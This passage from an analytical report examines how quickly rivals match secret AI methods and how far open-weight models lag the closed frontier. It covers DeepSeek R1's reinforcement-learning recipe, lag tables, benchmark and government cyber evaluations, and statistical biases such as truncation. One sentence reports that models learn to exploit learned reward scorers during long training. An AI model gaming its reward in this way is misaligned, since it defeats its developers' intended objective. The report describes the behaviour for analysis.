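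Several companies meanwhile released reasoning models without explaining how they had built them. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, and claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two sets of mathematics problems. A week later, Alibaba released QwQ, an openly licensed model that Willison (2024) described in *QwQ* as clearly inspired by o1. Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December (Willison, 2024, *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*). By then, *o1-Coder* (2024) had also listed k0-math, Skywork o1 and the Shanghai AI Lab's InternThinker among the industrial releases.

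DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a technical report, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. The method was simpler than many of the guesses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek gave the DeepSeek-V3 base model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a single correct result or code that has to pass tests. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the required format, but not for the reasoning steps themselves.

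The training used GRPO (see the previous section), with sixteen answers to each question. Each answer's reward *r*ᵢ became an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0 (ignoring the format reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones, with limits on how much it can change at a time. If all sixteen answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from their correctness, so the questions have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

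R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each, and produced about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. DeepSeek's engineers avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, whether step by step or as a whole, because they had found that models learn to exploit such scorers in long training runs.

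R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of the method, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

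Whether DeepSeek had matched OpenAI depends on the test. DeepSeek described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Compared with the scores OpenAI had published in September, R1 was ahead on the mathematics exam AIME (79.8% against 74.4%), level on the general-knowledge test MMLU (90.8% for both) and behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 77.3%). *Reasoning Revealed* reports the same pattern for the earlier R1-Lite-Preview, which was ahead of o1-preview on AIME (52.5% against 44.6%) but behind on GPQA Diamond and a test of practical coding. DeepSeek's models caught up first on mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

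R1 roughly reproduced o1's results, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it reproduced the method. In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) still called o1's precise techniques "largely a mystery". DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's own models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by those models, but says DeepSeek didn't include them on purpose.

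The lag here also depends on the start date chosen. OpenAI didn't release the full o1 until 5 December 2024, only 46 days before R1. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI opened applications to test o1's successor, o3, on 20 December, so it had shown a better model a month before DeepSeek matched o1.

### Olympiad mathematics and other cases from 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that a model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind announced the same result on 21 July. Two days was too short for either company to have copied the other. Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 is meant to reflect this kind of independent development.

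DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, noted that anyone could now download a model with gold-medal scores, which only proprietary models had achieved before. The model used a large amount of computation per problem to reach those scores, and it also came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

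OpenAI and Google had released their models' proofs but not the training methods. DeepSeek couldn't apply R1's recipe directly, because olympiad answers are proofs, which a program can't check against a single correct number. In January, *DeepSeek-R1* had described reinforcement learning without a reliable checker as an open problem. DeepSeek instead trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward for a second model that writes them. OpenAI and Google may have used a similar method or a quite different one.

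The match is also a little weaker than it looks. OpenAI's and Google's models attempted new problems, but those problems and their solutions had been public for four months by the time DeepSeek released its model. And a gold medal covers a range of scores, so two models can both earn one without being equally good.

In two other cases from 2025, DeepSeek matched the scores of a model whose methods were secret, but no one showed that it had reproduced those methods. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May, approached the performance of OpenAI's o3. That was a little over five months after OpenAI first presented o3, but only six weeks after it released the model in April. On 1 December, DeepSeek released a version of V3.2 called Speciale, which it said rivalled Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the United Nations University article *Inside DeepSeek's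 End-of-Year AI Breakthrough*. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro only thirteen days earlier. No developer could have studied that model, worked out its methods and trained a rival in that time, so DeepSeek must have been working in parallel, and the table below leaves Speciale out for that reason.

| Original and date first shown | What outsiders had | Outside match | Lag (months) | What the match achieved |
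|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A paper, but no weights or training software | DeepMind, Gopher, trained by Dec 2020 | 7 | Better scores with a different model |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | The paper and better open-source tools | Meta, OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | Same architecture, similar scores |
| AlphaFold 2, Nov 2020 | Five design points | University of Washington, RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 | About 80% against 90% |
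| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | A paper, but no code | Chai Discovery, Chai-1, Sept 2024 | 4 | Similar accuracy on one type of prediction |
| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | A blog post and sample chains of thought | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview, Nov 2024 | 2 | Ahead in mathematics, behind in science |
| o1, Sept 2024 | The same | DeepSeek, R1, Jan 2025 | 4 | Roughly level overall |
| o3, Dec 2024 | Test scores, then access to the model | DeepSeek, updated R1, May 2025 | 5 | Close, but not level |
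| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Announcements and the models' proofs | DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath-V2, Nov 2025 | 4 | Gold-medal score on the same problems |

### Why the list favours successes

The median lag is between four and five months, taking the quickest match for each of the six originals and counting o1 and its preview as one. That is shorter than the seven months for the published techniques in the previous section. The difference probably comes from how cases get onto the list, not from secrecy making methods easier to copy, because a secret method is included only if somebody matched it and people noticed.

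The table leaves out secret methods that nobody has reproduced, which are censored cases. If there are six of them from the same period, rivals succeeded within eight months only 50% of the time, rather than almost always, as the table suggests. Nobody knows how many such methods there are. Some may be inside products whose makers have never mentioned them, so outsiders wouldn't know there is anything to reproduce.

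Failed attempts are a little easier to find than methods nobody tried to copy. Cottier found only one other project explicitly trying to replicate GPT-3, run by an independent research collective called EleutherAI, and it hadn't succeeded. By early 2022, EleutherAI had used donated computing power to train a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The table gives 23 months for Meta but omits EleutherAI.

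Even where a match exists, it is usually impossible to tell whether the outsider found the same method, because nobody can compare the two until the inventor reveals the original. OPT-175B is a confirmed reproduction of GPT-3, but OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture from the start. RoseTTAFold turned out to differ from AlphaFold 2, which processes positions in space only after it has finished with the other two tracks. OpenAI has not released the details of o1's training, so nobody outside the company can make the comparison for o1 yet. If a forecaster counted only confirmed reproductions of methods whose details were secret at the time, the table would have no entries.

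Publication can also limit the lag that can be observed. DeepMind kept AlphaFold 2's details secret for seven and a half months, so no lag under secrecy could have been longer. If RoseTTAFold's developers had needed another year, they would have finished after DeepMind published its paper, and nobody would have counted their work as reproducing a secret method.

A list based on public releases can also overstate lags, because a laboratory can reproduce a method without announcing it. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, the release dates overstate Anthropic's lag by a factor of about ten.

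## How far behind the closed frontier are open models, and is the gap shrinking?

Lists of reproduced methods include only the matches somebody noticed. Benchmarks are more systematic because testers run the same tasks on open and closed models, whether or not one developer was trying to copy another. But they measure the gap in capability, not how soon open developers learn a closed model's methods. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put that gap at about two to ten months and differ on whether it is shrinking.

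### Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Epoch AI compared open and closed models from January 2023 to October 2025 on its capabilities index, the ECI. Open models lagged by 3.5 months on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For the first five months of 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

These two figures don't show that the gap grew. Four months is well within the first figure's interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. In 2025, it measured how much later open models reached each ECI score that both open and closed models had reached, then averaged those lags across scores. In 2026, it took the best open model so far on each date, measured how long ago the closed frontier had last been at that level, and averaged across dates.

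A gap calculated daily grows by one day each day until the next good open model comes out. In Raschka's example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though its score hadn't changed. An average of the daily gap therefore includes the wait between open releases, while a lag measured at release doesn't.

Epoch AI also uses a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. Because ECI scores are estimates, it resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI counts the two as level. Noisier scores make this threshold easier to meet, so poor data shorten the measured gap. The lenient test is why the average gap is four months, rather than the six mentioned earlier for a strict comparison.

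Raschka uses another composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which has the same scale for all dates. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at its release. If only American open models counted, the gap on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93.

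### Tests run by governments

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones, but V4 Pro was open and was the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

The method comes from educational testing. Item response theory uses one set of exam results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

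*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. That difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

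DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. By CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests each side used. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, by one to five percentage points. It did much worse on three others:

- 44% against 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating software into another programming language;
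- 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles;
- 32% against 46% on a set of hacking challenges.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones V4 Pro did badly on. But the tests could still happen to favor one side.

The next evaluation found a shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares Zhipu's June model with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, for overall capability, and with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, for cyber security. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of at most two months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, four points below CAISI's earlier result for Opus 4.6, but on PortBench it was 18 points below Opus 4.6.

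The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the gap in cyber security for longer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

The lower end of the new range comes from 70 tasks that each test one narrow skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The upper end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because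 it has few such simulations, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stay on a long task.

AISI used only 70 of its current 96 narrow tasks so that it could compare results over time, which suggests that the 2025 figure comes from those tasks too. If so, the gap on the same tasks shrank from between six and ten months to four or five. This is some of the better evidence that the gap is shrinking, but the recent figure is based on two models and one subject.

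When Kimi K3 came out in July, the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of its hacking ability did not give its lag in months. K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best models ran code of their choice in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 never did. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on that one benchmark, so any lag calculated from it would be very uncertain.

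Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 was the top open model on a cyber version of the ECI and matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier.

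Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's announcement in August. If so, those closed models date from mid-March to mid-April, and GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when it was announced. That would agree with an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) likened GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 129 days before GLM-5.3. So Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months doesn't necessarily mean that the cyber gap widened after AISI's tests.

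### Public and private tests

Several of these estimates suggest that open models do worse on tests that their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, introduced earlier, checks this directly, using roughly 110 threshold crossings from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. In spring 2026, the gap was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

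The most likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily on public tests, or on tasks that resemble them. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), they can afford to do this because a few leading American companies pay very large sums for new training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring), and companies that follow them, often in China, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on a popular benchmark if someone can build an environment that mirrors it. He is less sure that they will keep up in fields such as law, accounting and health care, where more of the data is private, but there are few good tests of those fields yet.

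The gap was also long on a test that few developers are likely to have prepared for, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trailed by about seven months on it in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its research. In May 2026, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of four months for general capability.

Hosting may also explain part of the difference between public and private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. This can't explain the eight-month gap CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips under its own control and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

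Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Testers send the ARC puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services, so those developers could in principle have seen the questions. Both kinds of access would favour closed models and lengthen the measured gap.

The private tests also cover different subjects from the public ones. All three of the study's "reasoning" benchmarks are private, so we can't use its data to separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject. CAISI's hacking challenges are public, and V4 Pro did badly on those too. The safest reading is that open models are further behind on unfamiliar kinds of task, which are more common in private tests.

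The quality of the scores also varies. According to the study's audit, one independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks. For four others, the scores came largely from developers or other submitters, or from tests run under different conditions. Few benchmarks include every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each apparent first crossing was plausible, and the researchers sometimes overruled it to accept more data.

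### How one model can have several lags

The measured gap can depend on the counting rule, even when the scores are the same. On Epoch AI's ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) scores 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 153.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) scores 151.6. The gap between the first closed model and the first open model to reach 150 is 8.4 months, from GPT-5 to Kimi K2.6. Counting instead from the first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's score, Gemini 3 Pro, gives a gap of five months.

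The threshold study uses the first rule. On one of its private tests, it finds a gap of about ten months for Kimi K2.5. That is how long the gap the model closed had been open, and the researchers acknowledge that the model itself was less far behind. Raschka uses the second rule, which measures how long ago closed models first reached the open model's own level. Both rules are backward-looking, but the first will usually give the longer figure because it includes levels that the open model has comfortably passed.

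The choice of test can make an even larger difference. The table compares a short and a long estimate of the lag for each of five well-known open models. Where a source names only the closed model that an open model matched, the lag is the time between the two models' releases.

| Open model | A short estimate | A long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 1 month: level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI | 16 months: level with GPT-4 in Epoch AI's 2024 report |
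| DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 3.5 months: the ECI | 9.8 months: level with Claude 3 Opus in yaroslavvb's analysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Apr 2026 | 2 months: DeepSeek's choice of tests | 8 months: CAISI's choice of tests |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 months at most: Zhipu's coding results | Almost 7 months: AISI's simulated network attack |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Under 37 days: ahead of Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite | 4.4 to 5.3 months: scaling01's estimate on the ECI |

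Estimates of the lag vary most for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's 2024 report matched it with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Raschka's estimate is 71 days, and counting back that far from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. On the 2025 version of the ECI, Epoch AI rated Llama on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which had come out 33 days before Llama.

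The estimates differ so much because closed models had hardly improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 but scored only about four ECI points higher. A small change in Llama's score, or in the rule for ties, could therefore change the estimated lag by more than a year. By the winter of 2025–26, closed models were gaining about four points in less than four months, so an error of the same size would have changed the lag much less. Lag estimates are least reliable when closed models are barely improving, as they were for many of the 2023 and 2024 figures.

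### The claim that catch-up time halves

SemiAnalysis makes the most precise claim about how the gap is changing. Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single set of benchmarks can't cover the whole history of language models, because developers eventually master each benchmark and people stop using it. They divide the history into three eras: early scaling (2022–2024), reasoning (2024–2025) and agentic (2025 onwards), named after models that carry out long tasks with tools. Each era starts with an advance by a closed developer, which other developers then work out how to match.

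For each era, they chose a set of benchmarks, gave the best result on each a score of 100 and averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. They ran most of the tests themselves, and served the open models with the software and settings of the time. This makes the scores more consistent than developers' own claims. A score of 100 means something different in each era, so gaps in different eras have to be compared in time rather than points.

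The time they compare is how long open models took to match the era's first closed model:

- In the early scaling era, that model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a score of 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July 2024. Counting from November 2022, Epoch AI's publication date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, this took about 20 months.
- In the reasoning era, it was o1-preview, which the updated R1 matched after 8.5 months.
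- In the agentic era, it was Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months.

Each lag is roughly half the previous one. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and both depend on which models the analysts chose.

The first lag is probably an overestimate. Llama scored 86, ten points more than needed, so an open model outside the chosen set may well have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner. On the ECI, Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, at 125 and a late version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 120, which suggests that DeepSeek-V2 did. Using DeepSeek-V2 would shorten the lag to about 17 months, or less if another open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo even earlier.

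Choosing a different closed model from the same era would change the lag much more. Cloutier and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out, with 94.1 points against 95.5. In the agentic era, GPT-5.2 came out only 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests, but open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. They started the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent, not because it had the highest score. With GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.2 as the three closed models, the lags are 7.5, 8.5 and 6 months, and the halving disappears.

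The middle lag depends on whether DeepSeek's original R1 counts as having matched o1-preview. If it does, as in the threshold study, the lags become 20, 4.3 and 4.8 months. They fall sharply once and then don't improve further, which is close to what the threshold study found.

Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their own staff still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, although K3 scores higher on their composite, and that developers can train for public benchmarks. If K3's scores overstate its usefulness, the short lags measured for the agentic era may understate how far behind open models are. The analysts chose newer benchmarks for that era to limit memorisation, but developers can train on similar questions without having seen the exact ones.

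### Which trends hold up

Most of the evidence shows that the gap fell sharply before early 2025. By Epoch AI's count, open models took about 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, but only a month to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet that July. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that open models took well over a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo but seven and a half months to match GPT-4o. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the frontier was flat in those years and scores were partly self-reported, but more than one index shows the gap shrinking.

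yaroslavvb's analysis is the exception. It shows the gap reaching a peak of 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The threshold study shows nearly the reverse, a gap that has grown since R1. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 only 25 days apart, so one study has its highest point almost exactly where the other has its lowest.

The peak looks like an artefact of the index. yaroslavvb applied a 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to models of every date. Early models score so low on its hard tests that their order is unreliable, and yaroslavvb had to exclude one small model that the index ranked above clearly stronger ones. The 9.8-month gap depends on Claude 3 Opus scoring at least as high as DeepSeek-V3. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scores well above Claude 3 Opus (132 to 127), and no closed model passed its score until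 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. That would make the gap 3.5 months, and most of the later decline would disappear.

The threshold study's finding that the gap grew after January 2025 is harder to dismiss, because the growth appears separately in the public and the private tests. But the growth is measured from an unusually low starting point, since R1 closed several of o1-preview's gaps at once, and the study's data end in spring 2026. Later measurements suggest that the gap is shrinking. Raschka's lags for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are shorter than R1's, and CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. AISI's cyber tests also found a smaller gap in 2026 than in 2025. These results fit a gap that widened during 2025 and then narrowed, although no single study covers the whole period with good data.

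The gap between open and closed models varies with the test used, and that variation is better established than any recent trend. For models released within a few months of each other in 2026, estimates range from about two months on benchmarks the developers chose to eight months or more on private ones. The comparison supports a shrinking gap only on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. It doesn't support a steady decline or increase since January 2025, or a halving with each era. A forecaster has to decide which kind of task matters before choosing a number, and has little reason to assume that the number will be smaller next year.

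## Do shorter recent lags mean that techniques spread faster?

In the table of fifteen published techniques, the lags of later adopters fall steeply with the year of publication. The median is 18.5 months for techniques from 2023, 14 for those from 2024 and 11 for those from 2025, and the only later adoption of a 2026 technique took 7 months. Lags can fall in this way even if every developer works at the same pace as before, so these figures alone don't show that developers copy each other more than twice as fast as they did three years ago.

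### Lags that have not finished

Suppose another developer adopts each new technique after 2, 6 or 12 months, with equal chance, and these odds never change. The true mean lag is 6.7 months. Someone who counts adoptions in December 2026 will get different answers for techniques of different ages:

| Technique published | Lags that can appear in the count | Mean lag in the count | Share adopted so far |
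|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 or earlier | 2, 6 and 12 months | 6.7 months | 100% |
| April 2026 | 2 and 6 months | 4 months | 67% |
| September 2026 | 2 months | 2 months | 33% |

The fall from 6.7 months to 2 comes entirely from the date when counting stopped. Statisticians call this right truncation, which occurs when the data include a case only if its final event happened before a cut-off date. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that group whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and anyone whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than 5. Patients who fell ill later therefore seem to have died faster, even if the disease hadn't changed.

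The error can be large enough to matter. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the time from infection to symptoms using COVID-19 cases recorded up to 20 January 2020. The mean was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. A quarantine meant to cover 99% of cases would have lasted 10 days by the first estimate and 14 by the second. The corrected mean changed little, to 4.84 days, with data up to 9 February.

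Truncation can also make a technique seem more likely to be adopted the longer it has been public. Suppose the chance of adoption is 8% in every month, and a researcher lists only the techniques that somebody adopted within a year. Among the listed techniques not yet adopted, the chance of adoption is 13% in the first month, 52% in the eleventh and 100% in the twelfth, because the list leaves out any technique that took longer. *Tricked by Truncation*, a study of how customers take up new products, shows that this false pattern can lead researchers to conclude that adopters influence each other when they don't. A forecaster who made the same mistake would expect adoption of each technique to speed up after the first developer adopted it.

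### Sorting by adoption date

A common way to avoid truncation is to group lags by when they ended. *How far behind are open models?* does this for benchmark gaps, dating each one by the release of the open model that closed it, so that gaps still open don't distort the latest figure. The same approach works in the example above. Techniques adopted in November 2026 can have lags of 2, 6 or 12 months, because they came out in September 2026, May 2026 or November 2025. If the same number of techniques comes out every month, the mean lag is 6.7 months, which is the correct figure.

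The approach gives the wrong answer when the number of new techniques is growing. Suppose it doubles every six months. For every 100 techniques that came out two months ago, only 63 came out six months ago and 31 came out twelve months ago. If a third of each group is first adopted this month, short lags outnumber long ones and the mean lag falls to 4.9 months. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls this dynamical bias. When the number of new techniques is falling, the bias raises the mean instead.

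Steady growth in the number of new techniques makes the average lag too short by the same amount every year, so it doesn't make lags appear to shrink over time. Growth would have to speed up to create a false downward trend. The closest available evidence is Türkoğlu's count of new architectures in Hugging Face's library, which more than tripled between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off at about 50 a year. If the number of new techniques followed the same course, lags sorted by adoption date should have seemed to lengthen as growth slowed. But a new architecture often contains no new technique, so the count is only a rough guide.

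### More followers

As noted earlier, first-adopter lags can shrink just because there are more developers. To see by how much, suppose each follower adopts independently, after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 12 months. The chance that one follower has not adopted by month *t* is e^(−*t*/12). The chance that none of *n* followers has done so is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

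e^(−*nt*/12)

The time until the first of *n* followers adopts is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of 12/*n* months. The first of three followers adopts after 4 months on average, and the first of six after 2 months.

Unlike truncation, this is a real change for the inventor, who has the technique to itself for half as long, and for anyone who wants to know when someone else will first offer it. But it doesn't mean that the technique has become easier to copy, or that any particular developer will have it sooner. To check whether individual developers have become faster, a forecaster can add up the time that all the followers spend waiting before the first adoption. Three followers waiting 4 months and six waiting 2 months both add up to 12 developer-months, so each developer adopts at the same pace in both cases.

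The calculation exaggerates the effect, because an exponential distribution allows a developer to adopt a technique within days. If testing and training take at least three months and the rest of the delay is exponential with a mean of nine months, the first of three followers adopts after 6 months on average, and the first of six after 4.5 months. Doubling the number of followers shortens the lag by a quarter rather than half. The effect is smaller still if the followers' delays have a common cause, such as waiting for the same software.

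Extra followers shortened two recent lags in the adoption table by only a month each. Without Upstage and Motif, the lag would have been ten months instead of nine for Kimi Delta Attention, and eight instead of seven for mHC.

An average can also change because new entrants differ from existing firms. INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998) describes marketing scientist Barry Bayus's study of about 600 desktop computer manufacturers and 2,800 brand models from 1974 to 1992. Bayus found that manufacturers weren't systematically shortening the lives of their own products, even though product lives seemed to be getting shorter across the industry. Newer firms tended to enter with older technology, and those products didn't last as long. Similarly, new developers that mostly copy existing designs would lower the average adoption lag without making any established developer faster.

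### More frequent releases

A developer that releases models more often waits less time to use a new technique. The developer in the earlier example, which starts a new base model every eight months, has an average lag of nine months, four of them spent waiting for the next training run. If it starts a base model every four months, the average wait falls to two months and the lag to seven, even though its engineers work no faster.

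Faster cycles and more followers together have a limited effect on the first-adopter lag, because testing, training and finishing the model still take five months. With three such developers on independent eight-month cycles, the shortest wait averages two months and the lag seven. With six developers on four-month cycles, the shortest wait averages just over half a month and the lag about 5.6 months.

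Many releases also give a developer no chance to change its architecture. Moonshot released new Kimi models in January, April and June 2026, but according to Raschka, all three kept the text architecture of Kimi K2, from July 2025. Moonshot's flagship didn't get a new one until Kimi K3, a year after K2. Moonshot therefore had one opportunity in a year to adopt techniques that need a new base model, even though it was releasing models every three months or so. Developers can adopt a technique sooner if it can be added to a finished model, as DeepSeek Sparse Attention can.

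Even a real acceleration can give a poor forecast if its causes don't continue. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* examines 31 electrical household goods in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of homes in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual market, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years. But rising incomes, the business cycle, demographic change and differences between the products explained almost all the variation in speed, and no trend remained after the study accounted for them. If adoption lags fell because laboratories multiplied and released models more often, a forecaster should predict the number of laboratories and how often they will release models, instead of assuming that lags will keep falling at the same rate.

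### Techniques that nobody adopted

Lags can also appear to shrink when developers become more selective. For example, if ten techniques come out in one year, other developers might adopt four after 4 months and four after 10 months, and ignore two. Two years later, twenty techniques come out, and developers adopt four after 4 months and one after 10 months, and ignore fifteen. The mean lag among adopted techniques falls from 7 months to 5.2, but the share of all techniques adopted within a year also falls, from 80% to 25%.

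It is difficult to tell whether this has happened, because few developers publish their failed experiments. *ArchSpace* (2026), which introduces a public platform for recording and testing architecture research, describes the trials behind most open models as inaccessible. There is therefore little record of which ideas developers abandoned, or why. Many proposals could have been abandoned. For example, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites about a dozen proposals for sparse attention that aren't in the adoption table, including XAttention, PowerAttention and DashAttention. Some may have reached a released model, but someone would have to check each one to find out.

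### Corrections from the statistics of delays

The best remedy is to start with a list of published techniques instead of a list of adoptions. A technique that no one has adopted then stays in the data as a censored case. Standard survival methods can account for censored cases, as they do for patients still alive at the end of a medical trial, but not for cases missing from the data altogether. *Tricked by Truncation* compares four ways of dealing with missing cases and finds that only one fully protects against a false appearance of contagion. That method changes the likelihood, the formula that measures how well a model fits the data, to reflect that only completed cases could be observed.

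Seaman and colleagues describe another correction, which works backwards from the longest lag. If the example with lags of 2, 6 and 12 months has 30 techniques in each of the three age groups, the count contains 60 adoptions by December 2026: 30 after two months, 20 after six and 10 after twelve. Their plain average lag is 5 months.

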